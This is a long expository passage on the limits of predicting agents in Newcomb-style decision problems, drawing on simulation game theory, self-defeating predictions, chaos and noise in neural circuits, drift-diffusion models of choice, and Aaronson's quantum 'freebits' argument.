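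*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) then gives the other player a coin whose outcome the simulator can't predict. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to deal with her. If the robot cooperates, each of them makes $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate, but not what it will actually do.

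Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He will notice that Alice would still lend him the money if she saw that the robot cooperates 99% of the time, so he lowers the figure to that, and then further. At 85%, Alice only just recovers the $2,000 she paid for the check. But she has already spent that money by the time she sees the figure, so she will lend whenever lending is then better than walking away. Bob can therefore go down to 100/120, or about 83%. Alice can foresee this. A check would leave her $2,000 poorer on average, so she doesn't pay for one, and without a check she doesn't lend.

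Like the agent with the 51% coin who faced the predictor with a cutoff, Bob makes himself as unreliable as he can while still getting the favourable response. Newcomb's predictor can tolerate this because she doesn't care about the money, but Alice stops making predictions, and Bob ends up with nothing as well.

Cooperation returns if Alice can also trust Bob partially, through a safer arrangement that makes each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, she prefers partial trust to full trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore usually sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, and occasionally one that always defects. If checking the robot costs $2,000, their payoffs imply that he sends the one that always defects 8% of the time, and that Alice checks about 31% of the time and otherwise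 trusts him partially. On average, she makes about $3,400 and he makes about $17,200.

Kovařík and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Knowing only the probabilities never produces an equilibrium that is better for both players in a game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. It does produce one in a broad class of games with partial trust, if the simulated player gains enough from full trust. The hitchhiker's case is of the first kind, because she sees whether the driver takes her to the city before deciding whether to pay. If the driver could read the exact probability that the hitchhiker would pay, a hitchhiker who cared only about money would make it just high enough to get a ride.

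The timing of the randomness also matters. Suppose Bob plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who can inspect his robot beforehand. If the robot picks each move with probability one third when the game starts, the inspection doesn't help his opponent. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, his overall odds are the same, but the inspection reveals the move. A predictor can discover the result of a random choice that was made before she looked. Similarly, a person whose moods vary unpredictably from week to week may still be easy to read on any given day.

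### Doing the opposite

An agent who learns the prediction can make it false without tossing a coin. Write P for the prediction, with 1 meaning that she will do something and 0 meaning that she won't. If she always does the opposite of what is predicted, her act is 1 − P. The prediction is correct only if P = 1 − P, which is true for neither 0 nor 1. Any prediction that the predictor announces to her will therefore be false, even if she is deterministic and the predictor knows everything about her and has unlimited computing power.

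Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* traces the history of this argument in the free will debate to Karl Popper's papers of 1950 and to later work by Michael Scriven and Donald MacKay. Popper argued from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no physical system can fully predict itself, and concluded that even a universe governed by classical mechanics would be indeterministic. Scriven's version is closer to the one above. He argued that nobody can compute and then reveal the decision of a person or robot that aims to prove the prediction wrong.

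Announcing a probability instead doesn't necessarily help. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts a man, Bob, with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. Once Bob is shown the probability that he will do something, he does it only if that probability is below 50%, so the machine can't show him a number that is right. The best it can do is stay near 50%, which is what someone who knew nothing about Bob would say.

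Bob can make every announced probability wrong only because he switches abruptly at 50%. If his chance of acting fell smoothly as the announced number rose, perhaps because he hesitated or left the choice partly to chance, some number would match that chance, and the machine could announce it and be right. For example, if he acted with probability 1 − p whenever the machine announced p, an announcement of 50% would be correct.

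Askell sets out the puzzle as three assumptions that can't all be true: one process always predicts correctly, another always does something other than the prediction it receives, and somebody can feed the output of the first into the second. Few people would give up the third. Askell is inclined to give up the first and accept that nobody can always predict an agent like Bob, but she doubts this should worry anyone much. The failures occur where the prediction affects the outcome being predicted, and it isn't surprising that prediction is difficult there.

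It is also not limited to people. Takács describes a box with a red lamp and a blue lamp, one of which will light at noon. By 11:59 a predictor must press a button if she has calculated that the blue lamp will light, and leave it alone if she expects the red one. A simple circuit with no will of its own detects whether she pressed the button and lights the lamp she did not predict. She is bound to be wrong, but anybody watching the button could correctly predict at 11:59 which lamp will light, as long as they kept the prediction to themselves.

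The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers similarly argue that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the same universe as the agent, the prediction reaches the agent, and the agent is disposed to defy it. Takács thinks they underrate the problem. She argues that once a predictor interacts with an agent, the two can no longer count as separate systems, so the predictor would have to predict herself, which is logically impossible for any system. She takes this to refute scientific determinism, the doctrine that science could in principle predict every event.

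That may be a good argument against a predictor of everything, but it isn't a reason to think that one person can't predict another's choice of boxes. Newcomb's predictor has to foresee only one act, and the agent can't see the prediction until after choosing.

### Sealed predictions

Aaronson makes this reply in general terms. The predictor can seal her forecast in an envelope for the agent to open after he has acted. Or she can send him an encrypted copy at the start and withhold the key until he has acted, so that he can check that she didn't change it. The agent can't deliberately defy a forecast he hasn't seen, but he can verify afterwards that she knew what he would do. Aaronson suspects that seeing this happen reliably would change a person's view of himself as much as hearing the forecasts in advance.

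The opaque box is this kind of sealed envelope, and a million dollars inside it stands for one of the forecasts. In Death in Damascus, Death also keeps his forecast hidden. He tells the agent that they will meet tomorrow but not where, because she would go to the other city if he named one.

Another argument relies on the time hierarchy theorem, a result about the limits of computing. A program can solve some problems in a given number of steps, but no program can solve them in far fewer. So predicting an agent's decision may take as much computation as he uses to make it. Aaronson accepts this but points out that it protects the agent only from predictors with less computing power than he has. A predictor who wants to foresee somebody else's choice needs only "a bit more". If an agent's decision takes n² steps on a problem of size n, a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate every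 decision of that kind. For a problem of size one million, that is about 0.14% more steps. The predictor also has to finish before the agent acts, so she needs a somewhat faster machine or a head start.

So neither logic nor computing prevents one agent from predicting another. Aaronson concludes that if anything does, it is a physical limit on how much information the predictor can gather about the agent, and whether such a limit exists is a question about brains.

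### When both boxes are transparent

Predictors can't always hide their forecasts. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Gary Drescher, the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. If a full box meant that the predictor expected her to take one box, and an empty one meant that it expected her to take both, she could prove the predictor wrong every time by taking both boxes when she saw the million and leaving the $1,000 behind when she didn't.

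The actual rule avoids this. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects that the agent would take one box on seeing both boxes full. Topper states it in the same way, as does *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). The forecast is about what the agent would do in a certain situation, and it can be correct even if that situation never arises. An agent has four possible policies, and against a perfect predictor they lead to these results:

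| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Which simple forecast of her act could come true | What she gets under the actual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | "one box" | $1,000,000 |
| takes one | takes both | either | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes both | "both boxes" | $1,000 |
| takes both | takes one | neither | $0 |

The defiant agent is in the last row. She would falsify any simple forecast of her act that she saw, but the predictor can still forecast how she would respond to each arrangement of the boxes. The predictor foresees that she would take both boxes if they were full, and so leaves one empty. The predictor can also foresee that she will then take only the empty box, out of spite. Both forecasts are correct, and the agent gets nothing. Bob might enjoy proving a machine wrong, but defiance here would lose him about a million dollars without proving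 the predictor wrong.

By contrast, the agent in the second row does whatever the boxes suggest, so either simple forecast would be self-fulfilling. The predictor couldn't tell which one to make even if it knew everything about her. The conditional rule solves this problem too.

Fiona, the FDT agent, models the two situations with separate variables, one for what her procedure outputs when she sees the million and one for what it outputs when she sees an empty box. The prediction depends only on the first. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she wins $990,010 on average if she would leave the $1,000 beside a full box, and $11,000 if she would take it. The last $10 of the $990,010 comes from the 1% of games in which the predictor errs and Fiona, seeing an empty box, takes the $1,000.

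Eve, the EDT agent, takes both boxes when she sees the million, just as she would refuse to pay the driver once she had reached the city. The predictor foresees this, so Eve usually sees an empty box. She would have taken only one box if she hadn't been able to look, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that she would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she should pay up to $979,000 for it.

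In everyday life, people often reveal what they expect by acting on it. A borrower who gets a loan learns that the lender expects her to repay it, and a hitchhiker who gets a ride learns that the driver believed her promise. Either could then do the opposite of what was expected, so the lender has to consider what the borrower would do once she had the money, and the driver has to consider what the hitchhiker would do once she reached the city.

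These conditional forecasts don't have to be more accurate than the driver's, because an FDT agent should leave the $1,000 under the same condition that makes it worthwhile for the hitchhiker to pay.

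## A chaotic brain

A predictor who wants to simulate an agent's brain must first measure it, and every measurement contains some error. In a chaotic system, unlike in most machines, a small initial error grows exponentially, so even a forecast that starts out nearly perfect soon becomes useless. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, however intelligent the predictor is.

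Their argument works even if the laws of nature are deterministic, so that exact knowledge of the present might allow an exact forecast. Approximate knowledge of a chaotic system soon stops giving even a rough forecast, and heat and quantum effects prevent anyone from knowing a brain's state exactly. If the brain amplifies these tiny uncertainties from molecules to cells, then to networks and behaviour, a better scanner will hardly help. AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

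### How fast errors grow

The Lyapunov time of a chaotic system is the time in which a small difference grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Write τ for the Lyapunov time and ε for the error in the first measurement. After a time t, the error has grown to ε × exp(t/τ). If a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some size D, it lasts for

T = τ × ln(D/ε).

Because of the logarithm, even large gains in precision extend the predictor's forecast only a little. Suppose the Lyapunov time is half a second. If she measures the brain a million times more precisely, her forecast lasts longer by 0.5 × ln(1,000,000), or about seven seconds. Another millionfold improvement adds another seven seconds. To forecast a minute ahead, she would need an initial error about 10^52 times smaller than D.

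Heninger (2023) illustrates this with pinball. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces.

Newcomb's predictor needs a forecast that stays accurate from when she fills the box until the agent chooses. Weather forecasters can start again every day from new measurements, but she can't revise her prediction after filling the box. If the agent chooses an hour later and the choice depends on the exact state of a chaotic brain, better measurements won't help her.

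### Chaos at many scales

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in nervous systems, much of it from a 2003 review by Korn and Faure. The standard equations for a nerve cell's voltage, which Hodgkin and Huxley derived from experiments on squid, have steady, rhythmic and chaotic solutions. Experimenters have seen all three behaviours in real cells, though some of the stimulation was far from natural. Neurons that are regular on their own can also become chaotic when connected. In one such group, from the brainstem of guinea pigs, small differences doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

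Sensory systems can switch into and out of chaos. The retina responds to a slowly flashing light in the same way at each flash. Above about 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, the response is chaotic, and people say that the light flickers. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smells is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

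Researchers disagree about whether the normal human brain as a whole is chaotic. Most of the data come from EEGs, in which each electrode on the head records the combined signal of millions of neurons. Some studies found signs of chaos in normal EEGs, but others showed that certain kinds of random noise produce the same signs. If the signal is chaotic, it involves so many variables that reconstructing the underlying motion is very difficult.

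The "0–1 test", which *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* (2024) applies to brain recordings, illustrates the problem. It uses the recorded values to move a point around a plane. At step n, the point moves by φ(n) × cos(cn) in one direction and φ(n) × sin(cn) in the other, where φ(n) is the recorded value and c is a constant chosen at random. The point stays within a limited region if a periodic process produced the recording, and wanders off as in a random walk if a chaotic process did. Purely random values would also make it wander off, so a predictor needs other evidence to tell chaos from noise.

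*Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent, the inverse of the Lyapunov time, during two kinds of meditation. The exponent was lower in jhāna, a state of deep absorption, than in mindfulness. Brain signals were also more varied in jhāna, and across the data more varied signals were less chaotic (a correlation of −0.95), so a complicated signal is not necessarily chaotic. The comparison doesn't establish how many seconds ahead anyone could forecast a brain in either state, and such estimates depend on the assumption that the signal is not mostly noise.

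The clearest case is an epileptic seizure, when the EEG is chaotic and small differences double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. This is the only doubling time that AI Impacts gives for a whole brain, and it doesn't quite support the claim that a copy would fail within a second. In one second, an error would double only two or three times. A copy that began with an error of one part in a million would match a brain in seizure for 6 to 10 seconds. With the guinea pig figure, the same copy would fail in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. "About a second" is a reasonable guess between the two, but nobody has measured it in a healthy human brain. Newcomb's predictor needs a forecast that lasts much longer than any of these times, so the difference hardly matters for her.

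### What one extra spike does

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of one extra spike in a single neuron of a living rat's barrel cortex, which processes touch signals from the whiskers. The extra spike produced about 28 more among the neurons that received it and detectably raised the local network's firing rate.

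If each of those 28 had the same effect, the fifth step would produce about 17 million extra spikes. Activity in the cortex doesn't grow this way because inhibitory neurons limit the total. But the disturbance can still change which neurons fire and when. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information.

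Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, came close to testing the claim about brain copies. They used a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Real synapses are unreliable, and between some cortical neurons a signal may get through only about 10% of the time. The model uses random numbers to imitate this unreliability.

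They ran the model, saved its complete state, and restarted it twice from that state with different random numbers, so the two runs began as perfect copies. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference between a neuron's voltages in the two runs had reached more than half of its final value. A slight resemblance lasted for about 400 milliseconds, after which the two runs were no more alike than runs from different starting states.

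Much of this divergence came from the unreliable synapses, which add noise, not chaos. So Nolte and colleagues also made the model deterministic, by using the same random numbers in each run, and added one spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge. They concluded that the circuit is chaotic and that chaos amplifies the noise from the synapses. When they surrounded the model with six more like it, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, the rate of divergence hardly changed.

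Noise is worse for the predictor than chaos alone. If the brain were chaotic but free of noise, she could predict a few seconds further ahead by measuring its starting state more precisely. But if synapses fail at random, she could not know which ones are about to fail even with a perfect measurement of that state.

Theory suggests that the amount of chaos varies from moment to moment. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, simulated networks of neurons and varied how abruptly a spike begins. A neuron is especially sensitive to incoming spikes while its voltage is climbing towards a spike. If spikes start gradually, many neurons are in this phase at any moment, and there is instability throughout the network. If spikes start abruptly, few neurons are in this phase when a signal arrives. The network is then nearly stable for long periods, with short bursts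 of intense chaos in between. Engelken and colleagues call this "sparse chaos" and think that real cortical neurons are tuned to it. In some of their networks, chaos disappeared once spikes started abruptly enough, but networks with strong excitation stayed chaotic.

Through all these changes, the distribution of firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes stayed almost the same. An observer couldn't tell a very chaotic network from a nearly stable one from these statistics alone, and a predictor who needed only the statistics wouldn't need to know how chaotic the network was.

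### When input overrides the chaos

The same circuits can still respond very consistently to an outside signal, even a fairly weak one, which helps explain how a brain can do anything reliably. Nolte and colleagues sent their model a pattern of spikes that other researchers had recorded in a rat's brain while its whiskers moved. They again restarted the model from a saved state with different random numbers. Individual neurons' voltages diverged between runs as quickly as before, but the overall pattern of firing looked almost identical in both runs, and a few neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments every time.

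This signal came through a small share of the circuit's connections, about 7% in the layer that received most of it. When Nolte and colleagues cut the signal off from the rest of the network's response, most neurons became much less reliable. The connections that amplify a stray spike can therefore also amplify a signal and make the response to it more consistent.

Experiments on live animals support this. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from the barrel cortex of mice that were moving their whiskers to touch things. More than 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-long windows just after a touch. If spikes arrived independently at random, the variance in their number would equal their average number. The actual variance was smaller, and often as small as possible given that a neuron can't fire a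 fraction of a spike.

These results show that a brain can respond predictably to a stimulus even when its exact state is unpredictable. But making a decision is different from responding to a touch on the whisker. Someone choosing between boxes may spend a long time without new outside input, and her brain may then behave more like the undisturbed model.

### From spikes to choices

London and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the noise they measured. A brain that can't rely on the timing of individual spikes must either send signals in large synchronized volleys, which they rarely saw, or use firing rates. They think the brain mainly uses rates. Rates are averages, and averages can be predictable when the individual spikes are not. If 10,000 neurons have independent noise of equal strength, the noise in their average is a hundredth as strong.

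The noise averages out only if the neurons' errors aren't strongly correlated. In the networks that Engelken and colleagues simulated, the average correlation between two neurons was inversely proportional to the size of the network, so averaging still worked. Nolte and colleagues' results give less support for averaging, because the circuit's total firing also diverged between runs when there was no outside signal.

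A single neuron can occasionally affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* (2013) cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents could detect electrical stimulation of one cell in the barrel cortex, though the stimulation produced a rapid train of spikes rather than just one.

Heninger and Johnson call the claim that chaos makes all human behaviour unpredictable clearly false. The parts of the brain that matter for a particular choice may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict each other by using their own similar brains as models, as the twins in the prisoner's dilemma do.

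They doubt that the averaging always works. A computer is predictable because each of its bits is either 0 or 1, and small disturbances inside a chip don't flip them, so engineers can ignore everything smaller than a bit. AI Impacts argues that the brain has no level like this that is always free of chaos, since neurons, networks and perhaps even some molecules can all amplify smaller uncertainties. Microscopic noise in at least some parts of the brain, at some times, might therefore affect a person's behaviour. A predictor needs to know how often this noise would change the person's choice.

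### A model of a noisy choice

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to describe a choice between two options. The person keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. Her reasons push the total towards one option at a steady rate v, called the drift, while noise of strength s jostles it in both directions. If the total reaches a, she chooses the option that her reasons favour. If it reaches −a first, she chooses the other one. The chance that she chooses the favoured option is

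1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²)).

A predictor who knows v, a and s but can't foresee the noise should always predict the favoured option, and this formula gives the share of her predictions that will be right. That share depends only on va/s², which is large if the person has strong reasons, waits for a lot of evidence or has little noise in their brain.

Suppose a predictor copies the person's brain, lets the copy choose once, and predicts that the original will do the same. If the copy diverges before the choice begins, the noise in the two brains is independent. If each picks the favoured option with probability q, the prediction is correct with probability q² + (1 − q)².

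| va/s² | Best predictor is right | Copy that has diverged is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 61% |
| 1 | 88% | 79% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

So noise often decides close choices but rarely clear ones. When va/s² is 2, a copy whose spikes no longer match any of the original brain's still makes the same choice 96% of the time. The predictor can be more accurate if it runs many copies and goes with the majority, as Yudkowsky's predictor does with Andy. If 999 Andys in every 1,000 take one box, va/s² is about 3.5. If disturbing a few neurons splits them 70 to 30, va/s² is only 0.42. Yudkowsky guesses that most people have firm opinions about Newcomb's problem, which would mean that their va/s² is high.

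Even at 0.5, the noise doesn't remove an FDT agent's reason to one-box. A predictor who fills the box if a single copy of the agent takes one box is as likely to fill it as the agent is to one-box. The agent can expect about $731,000 if her reasons favour one box, but about $270,000 if they favour two boxes just as strongly.

In this model, more careful people are easier to predict. If someone with a va/s² of 0.5 waits for twice as much evidence, her va/s² rises to 1, and she picks the favoured option 88% of the time instead of 73%. On average, she takes about 3.3 times as long to decide.

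The model treats noise as random, whereas chaotic behaviour is always deterministic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The difference doesn't matter to a predictor who can't follow the chaos. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues similarly that chaos can't do anything predictably useful for a brain that a random-number generator couldn't do equally well.

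A more serious limitation is that psychologists mostly use the model for quick choices, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Someone who thinks about Newcomb's problem for an hour may come across new arguments, so her drift may change. The value of va/s² for such a choice is unknown.

Even choices that look like pure close calls can have a drift. The people who pressed G or H for Aaronson's program had no reason to prefer either key, so va/s² should have been zero, but they fell into patterns that the program could exploit. AI Impacts suggests that animals may use chaos as a source of randomness when being unpredictable helps, but if so, the people using Aaronson's program did this poorly.

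### When the odds themselves shift

Heninger and Johnson reply to the argument from stable statistics by suggesting that even the brain's long-term statistics might be unpredictable. For a simple chaotic system, the University of Chicago's *Modeling Chaos Using Machine Learning Emulators* describes short-term forecasts and long-term statistics as the best anyone can hope for. But the brain's chaos may be non-stationary, meaning the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. It may also be multistable, so that a tiny difference at the start puts the brain into one of several quite different patterns of activity. A predictor would then not know which odds to use.

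In the drift-diffusion model, this would mean that chaos changes the drift as well as adding noise. How much this harms prediction depends on whether the drift changes direction. Suppose va/s² is equally likely to be 1 or 3 on a given day and the predictor can't tell which. If she always predicts the favoured option, she is right 94% of the time, not much less than the 98% she would achieve if the ratio were always 2. But if the drift is equally likely to favour either option, with a strength of 2 each time, she can be right only half the time, even though the person seems decisive in each choice.

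In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the noise in the basic model would count as a slip. Drifts that change direction independently would count as a difference in reasoning, which weakens the case for cooperating more than a slip does.

Heninger and Johnson don't claim to know that this happens. AI Impacts says it is much harder to find out whether the statistics are chaotic than whether the brain is, and makes no strong claim about it. It adds that a brain's possible behaviours may be spread over an extremely large space, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict a whole conversation word for word. This is less of an obstacle in Newcomb's problem, where only two acts are possible and all the thoughts that lead to the same act count as one outcome.

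Everyday experience also suggests that many preferences don't reverse at random. The starving person in the desert will want the steak tomorrow as well as today. The LessWrong commenter grants that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but calls that "a crazy thing to expect anyway".

Another commenter points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where he can control it, rather than trying to calculate its whole path. Someone who predicts people for a living can similarly bet only on those with firm views, or ask questions to which most people have a clear answer. But Newcomb's predictor has to decide whether to fill the box for every player, including those whose reasons are almost evenly balanced.

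## Quantum noise and the brain that cannot be copied

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a brain, but better instruments can extend the forecast a little. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson asks whether quantum physics sets a limit that no instrument could get past, so that nobody could copy a living brain well enough to calculate even the odds of its choices. He describes one way it might, but he remains sceptical and argues only that the idea is coherent and that experiments could refute it. The question matters for Newcomb's problem because he thinks a reliable predictor must contain a copy of the agent.

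### A choice that could depend on anything

In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines an agent whose mind wanders as she stands in front of the boxes. She remembers Camp Kirkville, where a counsellor called Andrew scolded her for hiding candy bars. She counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know about the camp and know that she would think of it just then. Since she could have used any other memory instead, Aaronson calls predicting her choice "you-complete". Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. Similarly, anyone who could reliably predict her choice could predict everything else about her.

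Aaronson defines a person as anything that suffices to predict her future behaviour, so by his definition this predictor contains a second copy of the agent. The copy sees the same boxes and thinks the same thoughts, so the agent can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. One-boxing then makes sense even though her choice doesn't affect the past. Aaronson says this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

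The argument should appeal even to a CDT agent. Suppose she gives probability s to being the copy and, as Aaronson assumes, cares only about what the original wins. If she is the copy, taking one box gains the original M. If she is the original, it costs her k. One-boxing is better when

s > k/(M + k),

which is about 0.1% with the standard prizes.

A commenter called Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box the agent picks, which may involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she could base the choice on any memory she liked, so the predictor would have to account for all of them. Another commenter doubted that people can do this, since their computing power is limited. Aaronson then said that the predictor must foresee the choice and anything that might affect it, and so must create a copy of the agent, at least for the moment of choosing.

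His replies show that it would be very hard to predict an agent who might decide in any way. Most agents may still be easy to predict. Aaronson points out that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, but that this is easy to tell for most programs people write. Most people probably choose their boxes for one of the usual reasons and don't count letters. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the agent knew and accepted it.

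If 5% of people decide by some obscure memory, so that the predictor can only guess their choices, and she is right about 90% of everyone else, she will be right about 88% of the time overall without copying anybody's brain. Being hard to predict also loses the letter-counters money, for the same reason that tossing a coin usually does.

Aaronson's reason for one-boxing doesn't apply to a rough predictor, however. If the predictor relies on an hour's conversation and is right 60% of the time, the agent has no reason to suspect that she is a copy inside the predictor's head, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. An EDT agent still takes one, and so does an FDT agent if the prediction depends on how she reasons. A proof that nobody can copy a brain would therefore undermine Aaronson's case for one-boxing but not the EDT or FDT case.

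### Noise with known odds

Physicists have good evidence that quantum events are truly random. In one game, two players who can't communicate each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and answer with a bit. They win if their answers match, except when both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. If they can only agree on a plan in advance, they win at most 75% of the time. If they share a pair of entangled particles and base their answers on measurements of them, they can win about 85% of the time. Experiments on entangled particles agree with quantum mechanics, which rules out the particles having carried predetermined results for every measurement from the start. Aaronson concludes that determinism could be true only if there were signals faster than light, or a conspiracy involving every particle and every measuring device.

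Even if quantum randomness sometimes affects people's choices, a predictor who knew the state of an agent's brain could still calculate her chance of one-boxing, and could treat her like an agent who decides by tossing a coin. Physicists can likewise predict almost exactly what fraction of a large number of radioactive atoms will decay in an hour, though they can't predict when any particular atom will.

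Aaronson contrasts this with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which nobody can reliably express as a probability. Almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but people don't agree on the chance that humans will meet an alien civilization within 500 years. Programmers treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A bug that appears only when a random-number generator produces 3456 may be tolerable because it will rarely happen. A bug that appears only when the user types 3456 is more serious, because the user may need that number.

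Someone facing Knightian uncertainty might give a range of probabilities, such as a 10% to 30% chance that a homeowner will default on a mortgage. A predictor may be able to work with a range. If she knows only that an agent's chance of one-boxing is between 70% and 90%, she can predict one-boxing and expect to be right at least 70% of the time. If the chance is between 10% and 30% for an equally large group who lean towards two-boxing, her discrimination is at least 0.4. A range causes her serious difficulty only if it extends well to both sides of 50%.

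Some statisticians deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that a person's willingness to bet always reveals the odds she believes in. Aaronson replies that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet, and that people who start from different assumptions may never agree on the odds. Newcomb's predictor can't refuse to bet, since leaving the box empty is itself a bet that the player will take both boxes. Under Knightian uncertainty, the predictor could still guess, but she couldn't be sure her odds were right.

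### What the no-cloning theorem forbids

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a combination of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². After the measurement, the qubit holds no further information about α and β.

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would have to turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into two qubits that are both in that state, which multiplies out to

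α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

But quantum processes are linear, so a machine acts on a combination of states by acting on each state and combining the results with the same coefficients. A machine that correctly copied |0⟩ and |1⟩ would turn the qubit into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. This differs from two copies of the qubit unless α or β is zero, so no machine can copy every qubit, a result called the no-cloning theorem.

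The theorem doesn't apply to a state that someone knows how to prepare, because they can prepare another. It doesn't stop anyone from copying ordinary information, such as a text or the layout of a circuit. It also allows quantum teleportation, which recreates an unknown state somewhere else. The sender has to make a measurement that destroys the original, so two copies never exist at once.

Whether the theorem prevents a brain from being copied depends on where the information that affects its choices is stored. If all of it is in features that a good enough scanner could measure without disturbing them, such as the strength of synapses, the scanner could copy everything relevant. The predictor could then treat anything smaller as noise with known odds. Aaronson calls this separation a "clean digital abstraction layer" and says nobody knows whether the brain has one. If some of the relevant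 information is in quantum states, a scan fine enough to read it would also change it.

Even then, a coarser scan might be enough to build a digital double that could fool the person's friends for decades. Its choices might eventually differ greatly from the original's, but Newcomb's predictor has to predict only one choice, made soon after the scan.

One online commenter compared using the no-cloning theorem in this debate to hiring the world's best lawyer to fight a parking ticket, because brains are unpredictable for many ordinary reasons. Aaronson answers that future technology, such as swarms of scanning robots, might overcome any practical obstacle, so a permanent limit has to come from the laws of physics. The ordinary reasons are enough to make brains unpredictable to predictors limited to present technology.

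### Freebits

A predictor who can't copy a quantum state may still know the odds, because she may know what produced it. Aaronson gives the example of a beam of light whose polarization drifts for no known reason. If the light turns out to come from a laser in the next room, an observer can measure the laser, work out the drift and calculate the odds for each photon. He calls the laser a "past macroscopic determinant", meaning something large enough to measure without disturbing it that would have revealed the probabilities in advance.

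To prevent probabilistic prediction as well, a quantum state must have no such determinant anywhere in its past. Its history would have to run back undisturbed to the beginning of the universe, and no known law specifies the universe's exact initial state. Aaronson calls such a qubit a "freebit" if even the most complete physical description of it would leave Knightian uncertainty. If freebits reached a person's brain and affected her choices, no measurement of anything else would give a predictor the right odds.

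His best candidates are photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Many of them have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and they interact readily with matter. But he sees two serious problems. The hot gas that emitted the photons may count as a determinant, which would make their odds knowable. The photons also don't reach someone deep in a mine, and it would be odd if going underground made her choices more predictable. He concludes that these photons can't be the whole explanation, and that finding out whether freebits exist would require surveying every possible route from the early universe to a brain.

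### From a photon to an act

Aaronson imagines how a freebit could affect a person's brain. A single photon strikes an electron and slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that open to let a neuron fire. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and this makes other neurons fire until the person does something she would not otherwise have done.

The studies of rat cortex give some support to the later steps of this path, since they found that the effects of one extra spike spread through the local network. The earlier steps are less certain. Neuroscientists model the opening and closing of channels as random, but that randomness could come from quantum events or from the ordinary jostling of warm molecules.

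The philosopher Mark Balaguer put this question to several neuroscientists, and Aaronson quotes two of their answers. Sebastian Seung said it was more a question for physics than for neuroscience. Christof Koch said nobody yet knows how much of the noise comes from amplified quantum fluctuations. Aaronson also quotes a review by Haim Sompolinsky, who is sceptical that such fluctuations matter for thought but says science can't rule out an indeterministic brain.

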